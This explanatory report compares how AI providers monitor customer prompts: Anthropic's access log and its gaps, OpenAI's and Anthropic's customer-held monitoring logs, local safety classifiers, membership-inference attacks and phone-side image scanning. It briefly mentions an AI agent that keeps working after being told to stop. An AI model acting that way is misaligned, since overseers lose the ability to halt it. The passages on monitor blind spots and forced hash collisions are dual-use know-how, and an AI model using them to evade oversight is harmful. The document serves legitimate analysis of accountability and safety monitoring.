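Anthropic tells customers that "an empty feed means no human at Anthropic has viewed your content". The transparency log can't prove this. It can show that nobody altered the events that went into it, but not that every access produced an event. If an engineer read the stored text through a tool that Anthropic had forgotten to connect to the recording system, or an intruder copied the database, no event would be logged and the log's proofs would still be valid.

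A customer can partly test this by asking Anthropic to investigate an incident and checking that an `incident_response` event arrives with the right identifier, but that tests only the route that honest reviewers use.

Automated reading creates no access events, so classifiers may process all of the bank's messages without adding anything to the feed, unless they trigger a preservation. Leaving automated reading out of the feed was reasonable when software only scored text and people did the investigating. It will be harder to defend if Anthropic automates its investigations as planned, because the feed could contain fewer entries as software does more of the close reading.

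The service also covers only part of Anthropic's business. It applies to text that customers send through the Claude API, the interface that connects their own software to the model, and to Claude Code, the company's coding tool, when they use it with an API key. It also covers Anthropic's own platform on Amazon's cloud. It leaves out:

- everyone on a consumer plan, free or paid
- employees who use Claude through their company's Claude for Enterprise seats
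- files and batches of requests that customers upload for later processing
- Claude on Amazon Bedrock, on Microsoft Foundry and on the version of Google's cloud service that Google manages

Amazon and Google handle the data on their own platforms, so customers there have to rely on those companies' records instead. The omission of Microsoft Foundry is harder to explain, because Anthropic says it processes Foundry data itself.

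Companies that resell Claude inside a product for their own users can't enable the service either, so the people whose words a reviewer reads may be several steps removed from anyone who is told about the review. When a hospital receives an event, the patient described in the message learns of it only if the hospital passes it on.

### Google Cloud's access records

Google Cloud, which rents out computing and storage, has an older service with the same name. It is on by default for every customer organisation, according to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, whereas Anthropic's customers have to apply.

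| | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| How customers get it | On request, if eligible | On by default |
| Details of the employee | Team | Job category, employer, office country and current country |
| Reason codes | Four | Five |
| Link to a particular case | None | Support case number where there is one, and a shared identifier for accesses with the same justification |
| Customer approval beforehand | No | Optional |

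Google does not name the employee either, but its shared identifier lets a customer see that twelve accesses belonged to one investigation. One of Google's reason codes covers legal demands for data. None of Anthropic's four codes does, so it is unclear how a customer would learn that an employee had opened a message to comply with a court order.

Google's records have gaps too. According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, they omit access that the law forbids Google to disclose and access by its standard automated systems. Google says it checks that those systems run only code that several people have reviewed. It does log the actions of AI support agents under a separate job title, which is a precedent for recording automated investigators at Anthropic. An April 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Supported services* also warned that staff could sometimes access data in Vertex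 AI, Google's platform for AI models, without producing a record.

The optional approval step lets a customer refuse access before it happens, except in emergencies and certain other cases. This works well when an engineer wants to look at a broken database, but it would work badly for a misuse monitor because a customer planning an attack would refuse.

### Telling the public without telling the suspect

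Access records create a similar problem even without a veto. If the customer is the suspect, it learns from the record within two business days that Anthropic is investigating and which messages drew attention. Anthropic's documentation describes no exception for such cases.

Frankle, Park and colleagues had already studied this conflict in government surveillance. Their 2018 paper, *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, examined the court orders that US police use to obtain people's data from technology companies. Courts often seal these orders and forbid the companies to tell the person concerned, because suspects who knew about them would change their behaviour. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, affecting 57,392 accounts. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts often forget to unseal the orders, and proposed a public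 cover sheet for each one with basic facts such as the suspected crime.

Frankle and colleagues replaced the sheet of paper with cryptography. Judges, police and companies each post a commitment to a public append-only ledger, which fixes what a document says without revealing it. They also post zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. The police could use one to prove that a demand to a company matches a judge's order without revealing the target or the crime to the public. Another technique lets courts calculate joint statistics, such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times, without disclosing individual cases. The team's tests suggested that the system could handle the whole federal judiciary, which has about 900 judges.

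The idea of auditable surveillance predates the paper by Frankle and colleagues, which cites an earlier design by Kroll, Felten and Boneh with an encrypted log of surveillance actions. Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, had also applied similar tools to courts that interpret the law in secret. Frankle and colleagues turned the approach into a general framework for activities that have to be both secret and accountable, a description that fits a safety monitor's work well.

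They also acknowledged their design's main weakness, which is that no record-keeping system can use technology alone to guarantee that its entries match what happened. Their design reduces the problem by having several parties with different interests record the same event. They mention a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who forged judges' signatures to keep eavesdropping on a love interest for about a year. Under their design, the forged orders would have had no matching entries from a court.

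Only Anthropic writes the record of who accessed a customer's data. The closest thing to a second record is the log kept by the cloud company that holds the customer's encryption key, which lists each time Anthropic uses the key. If that log showed no use for a day, the customer would have good evidence that nobody had decrypted its stored messages that day. But in a busy workspace, ordinary processing uses the key all the time, and Anthropic's systems hold on to it for short periods, so a person reading messages may not add a separate entry. Reading content that Anthropic has preserved outside the key's protection adds no entry at all.

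## Monitoring logs kept by the customer

When Anthropic keeps the log of a customer's prompts, it also writes the only full record of who has opened that log. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system that lets the customer keep the log instead. The customer stores the text in its own cloud account, and the provider's software scans it for misuse that spans several days or accounts. The customer's staff investigate anything the software flags.

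OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) are both for organisations that the provider has approved. OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't extend to ChatGPT's consumer plans (Channel Insider, *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*). Having customers review flags would make little sense on those plans anyway, because someone planning a murder would be reviewing those on their own messages.

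### The dispute of August and September 2026

OpenAI previewed PSP on 19 August, ten weeks after Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect, and presented it as a way to keep offering ZDR. OpenAI's existing checks on ZDR traffic judged each exchange alone, so by introducing PSP it accepted Anthropic's argument for comparing requests. It added the example of an AI agent that keeps working after someone has told it to stop.

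Both companies therefore wanted stored text to compare, but they disagreed about who should hold it. In the view of Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. His comments appear in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report.

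That difference soon shrank. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, posted on 20 August that Anthropic was preparing a system that would keep data in infrastructure customers "own and control". Douglas said the company had been working on it with more than 100 customers. Working with that many customers takes time, so the project almost certainly began before OpenAI's preview, although the preview may have hurried the announcement.

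PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September. The company promised customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)" in a statement quoted by CX Today.

### What OpenAI stores and what it sees

OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by an AI consultancy that summarises OpenAI's implementation guide. For ZDR customers, the system works like this:

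1. A classifier refers an exchange for closer examination, or a sampling policy selects it.
2. OpenAI's system encrypts the prompt and the reply and writes them to the customer's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud.
3. The record stays there for 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy of the text.
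5. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity.

OpenAI's announcement confirms the last step, and its developer guide confirms that ZDR customers who use PSP must provide the storage. The 30-day period and the index come from Convective's account.

According to Convective, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record when a customer turns on customer-managed keys. Customers that leave them off presumably rely on OpenAI's key and the access rules of their own storage.

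OpenAI can also host the log. In August it described this as an option under development, with encryption keys that the customer would control. By late November its developer guide called this Private Retention and presented it as less optional. After written notice, OpenAI may declare a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer and then keep that customer's text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Its staff will not read them "unless required by applicable law". Private Retention works with only three of the API's interfaces. The Agents interface supports neither Private Retention nor ZDR, although misbehaving agents were among OpenAI's reasons for building PSP.

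Another setting, Safety Retention, allows OpenAI's staff to read any customer text that the classifiers flag as a possible violation. OpenAI can impose it on a particular customer, again after written notice, when that is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". The power is defensible because a provider needs some way to investigate a customer it seriously suspects. But it also lets OpenAI withdraw its promise about human reading from one customer at a time.

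### What Anthropic stores and who reviews it

EFS can keep the monitoring data in the customer's account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under the customer's own keys, access rules and audit logging. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems read "a rolling window of traffic" for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials and attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. Any flags go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them.

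Customers opt in separately to storing logs in their own account, using their own encryption keys, and having the review fully automated. A customer that chose only the storage would hold its own logs, but Anthropic's employees might still read the flagged ones.

The announcement doesn't give the length of the window. The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies. If a customer deleted everything after a day, the software would have little to compare, so Anthropic probably sets a minimum retention period.

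It is also unclear where the detection software runs. Douglas spoke of automated systems "we provide to you", which sounds like software on the customer's side. Wells Fargo, one of the banks involved in the design, said it keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but it warns that the customer's cloud company will bill for storage, reads, writes and egress (data leaving the cloud company's network). The egress charge suggests that at least some text leaves the customer's account for analysis.

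If the monitoring software runs inside the bank's account, the bank could block every outgoing connection except a narrow channel for flags, and watch that channel. If Anthropic's servers fetch the text, the bank can see the fetch but not what happens to the text afterwards. Neither company's announcement mentions secure hardware, which could give the bank signed evidence of which program had read its logs.

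| | Where the log is | Who reviews flagged text | What the provider's staff learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | Customer's storage | Customer | Category and severity |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI's storage | Customer, or OpenAI if the law requires it | Category and severity |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI's storage | OpenAI | The flagged text |
| Anthropic, EFS with every option on | Customer's cloud account | Customer | Not stated in the announcement |

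By early December 2026, OpenAI was further along than Anthropic. Its guide listed PSP among the settings for approved customers. In late November, Anthropic's list of Covered Models still stated that EFS "will roll out in phases beginning in Fall 2026". Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, gives broad availability that autumn as a goal and states that applying does not guarantee access.

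In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models under temporary ZDR, which Anthropic may withdraw, for example in response to misuse. For these customers, Anthropic has accepted for several months that it may miss attacks spread over many requests.

The customers Anthropic chose to quote in the announcement were pleased with EFS, but some of them had bargained hard. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic on who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could see and when a person could look. Stripe, whose security chief had endorsed the 30-day rule in June, welcomed the chance to keep conversation logs in its own Amazon account.

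OpenAI's early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to 金融界's *OpenAI将测试私人安全处理，预计9月推出* (2026). This Chinese financial news item is labelled as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence. CDO Magazine reports that Sunil Agrawal, security chief of the software company Glean, welcomed PSP and said it was important to control one's own data.

### The bank's four requests in each system

At the hypothetical bank, an intruder with four stolen passwords makes four requests over four days. Under PSP, as Convective describes it, an exchange is logged only if a classifier refers it or the sampling policy selects it. Each request looks ordinary, so the classifier may refer none of them.

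Suppose it refers none of the four exchanges, and the sampling policy picks one exchange in ten at random. The chance that all four enter the log is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, and the chance that at least two do is about 5%. To have a 50% chance of recording all four, OpenAI would have to sample about 84% of the bank's traffic.

The real odds could be much better, because a classifier that only decides what to save can be far more sensitive than one that blocks requests. Wednesday's list of payment servers might be enough to trigger it. OpenAI could also sample whole accounts instead of single exchanges. Saving less text protects the loan officer's note about a client's divorce, but it also makes a slow attack harder to see because, as Gogia observes, a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains something over time.

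EFS seems to favour detection. If its rolling window holds all the bank's traffic, it contains the four requests and also the note about the divorce.

Suppose both systems notice the pattern. Under either one, the bank's security team gets an alert. Under PSP, OpenAI also learns that the bank has set off, for example, a high-severity cyber alert. The team opens the four requests and calls the four employees. A reviewer at OpenAI or Anthropic could not have called them. One employee is on holiday, and another never lost a phone. The bank can reset the passwords within the hour.

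The bank does have to staff the alert queue itself, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security chiefs at regulated firms. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% for Anthropic's weapons classifier. At that rate, a bank with 100,000 exchanges a day would get roughly 50 flags a day, nearly all of them innocent. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would fill one employee's working day. A large bank can manage that, but at a small clinic the flags might pile up unread.

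If the bank keeps the logs, a colleague would read the loan officer's note instead of a stranger at Anthropic. That is better for the client, since the bank already has the information. But an employee who has asked the model how to report a manager for fraud might prefer a reviewer outside the bank.

### Whether this equals zero retention

Zero data retention (ZDR) limits only what the provider stores, so a log kept in the customer's own storage is compatible with it. OpenAI's Private Retention is not compatible with ZDR, and OpenAI does not call it ZDR.

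Under the older form of ZDR, however, nobody had to keep a log. Convective warns that customers using PSP now hold up to 30 days of encrypted AI interactions and must cover them with their own access controls and retention policies. A thief who breaks into the bank's cloud account and obtains the keys could take a month of conversations that might not otherwise have been stored. The change is smaller for a firm that already records its staff's use of AI.

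Both companies' promises also concern access by people. OpenAI says its personnel cannot reach the content because they have no copy of the customer's keys. Its software can still reach the content. In the usual arrangement, according to OpenAI's overview of its service for customer-managed keys, the master key stays outside OpenAI's systems, but the customer gives OpenAI a role with permission to encrypt and decrypt.

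If PSP works in a similar way, OpenAI's software sends a request to the customer's key service to unlock a record, then reads the plaintext and reports a category. Staff can't open the record by hand, but they write the software that does. A new version could look for more kinds of activity, or copy a sentence of the customer's text into the alert, and the encryption would not prevent either change.

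Customers gain some control because they can withdraw the permission, and their cloud company can log each time the provider's software opens a record. If software that normally reads each record once reads a bank's draft merger announcement forty times in a night, the bank can see this and ask why. But it can't tell from the log whether the software was looking for hackers. Gogia similarly called the design of PSP entirely feasible and verification the hard part.

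When the customer keeps the log, the provider's machines still process every prompt. Cognition, which makes AI coding agents, said in Anthropic's announcement that with EFS "customer data and identities never leave our side". That can be true of the stored log, but not of the prompts that Cognition sends to Claude.

### The exception for images of child abuse

Possible child sexual abuse material is the one kind of content OpenAI keeps whatever the customer's settings, including ZDR and Private Retention. OpenAI's software scans images and files when a customer submits them, and the company retains flagged images for manual review. Alerting only the customer would not meet OpenAI's legal duty to report such material.

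The exception covers images, not ordinary text, but the classifier will sometimes flag innocent ones. If a children's hospital submits photographs of a rash, the classifier may mistake one for abuse, and someone at OpenAI may then look at it. The hospital cannot prevent this by choosing different storage or keys.

The exception also shows that OpenAI's software can send a customer's content to a human reviewer while it processes a request. OpenAI's policy, not customer-controlled encryption of the log, prevents the software from doing the same with text.

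Anthropic's announcement of EFS mentions no such exception. But customers should expect one, because the same reporting law applies to Anthropic, and its access records already have a code for content it preserves for child safety reports.

### When the customer is the suspect

A fraudulent company that obtained EFS would receive the flags on its own fraud. Both providers approve customers before giving them these arrangements, which should keep out many such companies. Real-time classifiers also still block some harmful requests. OpenAI can act on the category and severity of an alert without reading anything. According to its guide to its safety checks, it has been able to cut off an organisation based on classifier scores alone since GPT-5.

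Anthropic's position is harder to assess because its announcement describes flags that go directly to the customer but doesn't mention any signal to Anthropic. If Anthropic receives no signal, a customer could ignore its flags indefinitely. If Anthropic receives one, even just a count, customers will want to know what it contains. Anthropic says its enforcement systems still apply to all traffic under its temporary ZDR arrangement, so it may well intend to receive some signal under EFS too.

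OpenAI's last resort against a suspicious customer is Safety Retention, which comes with written notice. Honest customers have good reason to want the notice, but it also gives a company that is concealing its own misuse time to stop or move elsewhere.

Stolen credentials are probably a more common problem than dishonest banks. The bank can deal with the intruder in the example because the intruder controls only employees' AI accounts. An intruder who controlled the bank's whole cloud account might also reach the log and the alerts, but would not reach a log kept by the provider. OpenAI's index offers some protection, since deleting a record would leave an index entry that points to nothing.

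### Appeals without shared evidence

If OpenAI restricts a customer because of a PSP alert, OpenAI's staff cannot see the text that triggered the alert. The customer can investigate using its own records and may choose to share some of them in an appeal. Sharing them is easy for a software company whose test code set off a false alarm, but a law firm whose client's documents triggered the alert may have to choose between disclosing privileged material and losing access to the model.

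OpenAI has to worry that a customer will edit the record or share only the harmless parts of it. If the index contained a hash of each record, OpenAI could check that the text it received was the text its software had flagged, but Convective mentions only an index and a storage reference. OpenAI and the customer could instead ask an outside lawyer, bound by confidentiality, to read the records and report whether the alert was justified. Neither company's announcement describes such an arrangement.

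Providers may also find it harder to correct their classifiers. Reviewers who clear false positives learn what a classifier gets wrong, but here they work for many different companies, each with its own rules about what it may disclose. Gogia told CBINEWS that ZDR had only moved the burden of investigation, not removed it, and that PSP was not a forensic record and OpenAI had not claimed it was. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, told Anthropic that they wanted to handle the investigations themselves. Their own staff already had the training and clearance to read such material.

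### Whether courts can reach the logs

Zero data retention (ZDR) shielded OpenAI's business customers from the court order in *The New York Times*'s lawsuit that required the company to preserve chats. Keeping the log in the customer's storage should preserve most of that protection against demands made to OpenAI. But OpenAI would still have its index and alerts, and a list of banks with high-severity cyber alerts might interest a regulator or a shareholder's lawyer.

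The customer is more exposed to legal demands than before. In US federal lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents in the other's "possession, custody, or control", which would normally include a log in the bank's own cloud account. A former employee who sued the bank could ask for it. Once the bank expects a lawsuit, it generally has to stop deleting relevant records, so it may have to keep logs beyond the 30-day limit. But the bank would know about the demand and could contest it.

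Under Private Retention, OpenAI would hold the encrypted text, and its terms allow human review if the law requires it. If the customer controlled the key, an order to hand over the records might produce only unreadable data. But OpenAI's software needs permission to decrypt the records to monitor them, and a court might ask why OpenAI could not use that permission to comply. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but found another way in before the courts settled whether Apple could be forced to do so. The bank could withdraw OpenAI's permission to decrypt, but that would also stop the monitoring, and the bank would probably lose access to the model.

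## Monitors that run on the user's own device or servers

When a customer keeps its own monitoring log, the AI provider's software still reads the text. A monitor can instead run where the text already is, on an organisation's own servers or a person's phone, so no copy has to be sent elsewhere for checking.

Who controls the monitor matters as much as where it runs. A bank that installs a classifier on its own servers can change its rules or turn it off. If a company or a government puts a scanner on people's phones, the phones' owners usually can't do either.

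### Safety classifiers that an organisation runs itself

Several developers publish open-weight classifiers, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. OpenAI released one called gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. Most classifiers learn a fixed set of rules during training, but this one reads a written policy along with each message and reasons about whether the message breaks it. A bank that runs it can therefore change what the monitor looks for by editing the policy.

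Triton AI's *Safety and security*, a guide for developers at the University of California, San Diego, includes a sample policy whose only rule prohibits asking for credentials or secret keys. It advises developers to log each decision without the sensitive input and to keep the policy under version control, which records who changed it and when. An auditor would then have a dated history of the monitor's scope, whereas Anthropic's customers have had to compare old and new versions of a help page.

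In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared such classifiers with their own GLiNER Guard models on three public sets of test messages. The GLiNER Guard models are much smaller and score a message in one pass instead of writing an answer word by word. The comparison used F1, which combines the share of harmful messages caught with the share of flags that are correct, on a scale up to 100. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 83.3, and the most accurate GLiNER Guard model averaged 76.9.

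The paper gives speeds but no prices. The costs below assume that the organisation rents an Nvidia A100, the processor used in the tests, for $2 an hour and checks one message at a time.

| Model | Parameters | Average F1 | Requests per second | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 86.4 | 20 | about $28 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 80.9 | 1.3 | about $430 |
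| GLiNER Guard, fastest version | 145 million | 74.3 | 54 | about $10 |

Checking messages in batches lowers the cost further. A compact GLiNER Guard model handled 193 requests a second this way, at about $3 per million requests. At that speed, it could check the hypothetical bank's 100,000 daily exchanges in under nine minutes. The small models are weakest on the AI's replies and on languages other than English, so Minko and colleagues suggest passing uncertain cases to a larger classifier.

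The bank can't predict how many flags it will get from an F1 score alone. Suppose a test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages. A classifier that catches 77% of the harmful ones, and is right in 77% of its flags, has an F1 of 77 and wrongly flags 23% of the harmless messages. At that rate, the bank would get about 23,000 false flags a day. The real number should be far lower, because ordinary office messages are easier to judge than test items, which researchers often choose because they are hard. But the bank would have to measure it on its own traffic before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

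GLiNER Guard also finds names and addresses, so a bank could try to remove them before sending a request to an outside AI model. On a Russian-language test, the best versions, with help from other software, scored about 76 for names and 69 for addresses, which is too low to make a client's file anonymous.

### What a local classifier cannot do

If the bank also runs its main AI model on its own servers, no text leaves its systems. If its staff use Claude or GPT, a local classifier can stop some requests, but the provider still receives the rest and applies its own monitors to them.

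A local monitor also covers only one organisation. The bank could save the intruder's four requests, compare them and phone the four employees. But if the intruder tried the same thing at five banks, each would see only the requests made there. A provider that serves all five could compare the requests from every bank and warn the others once one bank discovered the theft.

The operator can also switch the monitor off. This matters little for an honest bank that wants to catch intruders, but a fraudulent firm would not install the classifier, or would delete the rule against fraud. A regulator could ask for the policy and the log of decisions, but neither would prove that every request had passed through the classifier. Because anyone can download an open-weight classifier, attackers can study it for as long as they like.

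### What a classifier reveals about its training data

A bank that runs a downloaded classifier keeps its own text in-house, but the classifier may carry traces of other people's text. A company training a classifier to recognise users in distress needs examples, and the most realistic ones are real conversations with people in distress. An attacker can use membership inference to try to work out whether a particular text was among a model's training examples. If that text is somebody's crisis chat, a successful attack reveals that the company used it and how the company labelled it.

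Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, tested how well a classifier's confidence scores reveal which conversations it was trained on. They used public datasets instead of a company's private logs, with emotional-support dialogues and therapy transcripts as examples of distress and ordinary chatbot conversations as examples without it. They trained pairs of classifiers with identical settings on separate sets of conversations. For the attack, they concentrated on borderline conversations, where a confident correct answer is more likely to come from memory than from a general rule.

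On the distress classifier, the attack recovered 19% of the training conversations at a 5% false positive rate, 3.5 times as many as existing methods. Because the attack targets borderline cases, the 19% figure probably applies better to those cases than to a whole training set.

The attacker must already have a copy of the conversation. If half the texts the attacker tests were in the training data, about 79% of the positive results would be correct, compared with about 4% if only one in a hundred were. The danger is therefore greatest from someone who already has good reason to suspect that the conversation was in the training data, such as a former partner who has kept screenshots.

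Hughes and colleagues also tested defences. Adding a little random noise to the scores weakened the attack slightly and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. More noise weakened the attack further. Training on several paraphrases of each conversation reduced the leak and improved accuracy. Repeating scarce examples word for word made the leak much worse. A company with few crisis conversations might be tempted to do this.

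Adding noise to a classifier's output helps only if the company controls that output. Anyone who downloads the classifier can run it without the noise, so for open-weight models the protection has to come from how the developer trains them.

### How a phone recognises a known image

Client-side scanning checks content on the user's device before encryption or after decryption. The best-documented proposals would scan photo libraries and messaging apps for images of child sexual abuse. A scanner for AI prompts would raise the same questions about who controls it.

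Scanners can recognise copies of known images with perceptual hashes. The ordinary hashes in a transparency log change completely if one comma changes, so they are useless for finding a photograph that somebody has resized or saved again. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that stays similar when the picture changes slightly. A simple one works like this:

1. Shrink the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares.
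2. Calculate the average brightness of the 64 squares.
3. Write 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others.

The result is a string of 64 digits. The string for a smaller copy of the same photo might differ in two digits, while the string for an unrelated photo would typically differ in about half. The scanner reports a match if the difference is small enough. Allowing larger differences catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures.

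Perceptual hashing finds only images already on a list. Finding new abuse images requires a classifier, and detecting grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them, requires analysing conversations. Accuracy claims for matching known images do not apply to either task.

### Apple's plan for iCloud photos

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The design had five steps:

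1. The phone would use a neural network called NeuralHash to make a perceptual hash of each photo.
2. It would compare the hash with an encrypted list, using private set intersection, a protocol that finds the items two lists share without revealing the rest. The phone itself would not learn whether the photo matched.
3. It would upload the photo with an encrypted voucher containing the result and a low-resolution copy.
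4. Apple could open the vouchers for matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches.
5. A reviewer would then look at the low-resolution copies. If they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports.

Apple also allowed an entry on the list only if child-protection organisations in at least two countries had supplied it, and it promised to refuse any government that wanted to add other material. Users could check that their phone had the same encrypted list as everyone else's, but they couldn't see which pictures were on it, because showing them the pictures would be a crime.

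Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 after strong criticism and "quietly shelved" it in 2022, according to Martin (2026), *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. That December, Apple announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos, which prevents Apple from reading them. In August 2023, it told a child-safety campaign group that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new ways to get at it and could lead to broader surveillance.

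In December 2024, a woman whose abuser had photographed her as a child sued Apple for dropping the plan. She sued on behalf of a group that her lawyers estimated at 2,680 victims.

### Why Apple required 30 matches

Even a very accurate scanner makes many mistakes if it checks enough photos. Suppose it falsely matches one innocent photo in a million, so that *p* = 0.000001, and a user has *n* = 10,000 photos. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

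1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *np* = 0.01, or about 1%.

The chance of at least two false matches is approximately (*np*)²/2 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. In general, when *np* is small, the chance of at least *k* false matches is roughly (*np*)ᵏ/*k*!, where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*.

| Matches required | Chance of wrongly flagging one account | Wrongly flagged accounts in a billion |
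|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 | about 50,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 6 million | about 165 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.2 trillion | almost certainly none |

Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be below one in a trillion per year. On these assumptions a threshold of five matches would be enough, so 30 left a wide margin for people with very large photo libraries. Apple also assumed a cautious error rate of one false match in a million photos, although its own tests had found only three in 100 million.

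The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that false matches are independent of each other. If a parent takes 40 nearly identical pictures of a baby in the bath and one falsely matches, many of the others probably will too. The formula also doesn't account for false matches that somebody creates on purpose.

A high threshold also has a cost for child protection, since someone with 20 known abuse images would never come to Apple's attention.

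### False matches and hidden purposes

Within two weeks of Apple's announcement, programmers found a version of NeuralHash already in the iPhone's software and produced pairs of different images with the same hash. They needed only a copy of the software and an ordinary computer. Apple replied that this was not the final version, and that a second, secret hash on its servers would check any matches before a reviewer saw them. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that attackers could force false matches and showed that altered images could escape detection.

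False matches also occur naturally. Brad Dwyer of Roboflow, a computer vision company, compared about 1.4 million images from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and found two pairs of different pictures with identical hashes, or two errors in roughly a trillion comparisons. Against a list of 500,000 abuse images, that rate would produce a false match for about one photo in a million, the rate Apple had assumed. The natural errors are therefore weak evidence against Apple's design. Deliberate false matches are more serious because an attacker could push someone past the threshold by sending them 30 prepared images, though Apple's second hash and human review might still protect them.

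Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, showed that a scanner can have a second function its users don't know about. They built a hashing algorithm that matched an ordinary one at recognising copies of listed images, but also identified a chosen person by their face 67% of the time. Whoever supplied the algorithm could turn on the face recognition by adding one illegal-looking image to the list.

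This requires control of the algorithm and influence over the list, so the danger comes from the scanner's supplier or a government that pressures it. Apple's rule about two countries would have made it harder to add the image, but checking that every phone had the same list would not have revealed the second function.

### The argument over scanning everyone's devices

Two months after Apple's announcement, fourteen security researchers, including two pioneers of public-key cryptography, published the best-known case against client-side scanning, *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They objected that it searches everybody's private material without suspicion, and compared it to bulk interception spread across people's own devices. Supporters answer that matching reveals nothing about innocent photos. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity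 that finds and removes abuse images, described the matching of known images as effective and privacy-preserving, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). That description is fair for a system that works as Apple intended, but less convincing for classifiers that look for new images or grooming, because these will send more innocent families' pictures and conversations to reviewers.

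Abelson and colleagues also argued that a scanner can search for anything, so only policy limits it to child abuse material. Scientists later predicted in an open letter that governments would extend scanning to terrorist recruitment, then other crimes and then dissident speech. The Canadian child-protection organisation protectchildren.ca asked in its reply, *EU academic letter response*, what basis the scientists had for calling the risk of abuse "extremely high". Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence, wrote in 2022 that they had found no reason why client-side scanning could not work safely in many situations. They proposed that several child-protection groups around the world vouch for the list.

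Their proposal would make it harder for one government to slip a political poster into the list. But Jain and colleagues' result means that somebody would also have to vouch for the algorithm, which is much harder than checking a list.

Another objection was security, because a scanner is an extra program on every phone. Abelson and colleagues warned that criminals, foreign governments or an abusive partner could exploit it. protectchildren.ca called a comparison with spyware "completely false and misleading", saying that scanning does not give anyone access to a device. Scanning does differ from remote access, but flaws in software that opens images have let spyware onto phones before, and a scanner has to open every image.

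The two sides also disagree about what counts as breaking encryption. protectchildren.ca says there is no technical link between scanning and encryption, which is correct in the narrow sense that the scanner doesn't change how messages are encrypted. However, people use encrypted apps to keep outsiders from learning what they say, and a scanner that reports matches defeats that purpose. IWF's *Europe in ‘last chance saloon’* (2025) argues for blocking known abuse images before anyone can share them. A phone that blocks an image without reporting it reveals nothing to outsiders, but it also prompts no investigation of the person who tried to send it.

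The critics also doubt that scanning would work well enough to justify the risks. A September 2025 open letter, which Muffett reposted in *it is simply not feasible to perform detection*, said that no filter could find known and new abuse images among hundreds of millions of users with acceptable accuracy. Child-safety groups put more weight on the harm that continues without detection. Eurochild's *This is sadly no April Fool’s joke* (2026), a statement by 247 organisations, called detection at scale "indispensable" because millions of abuse images and videos circulate online.

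### European Union law in December 2026

Under EU privacy law, messaging companies need a special exemption to scan private messages for child abuse. On 26 March 2026, the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the temporary exemption (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026), and the exemption lapsed on 3 April. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*.

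The EU restored the exemption in July, and it now runs until 3 April 2028. It allows companies to scan but does not require them to. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* explains that the exemption excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, and Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) names WhatsApp and Signal among the excluded apps.

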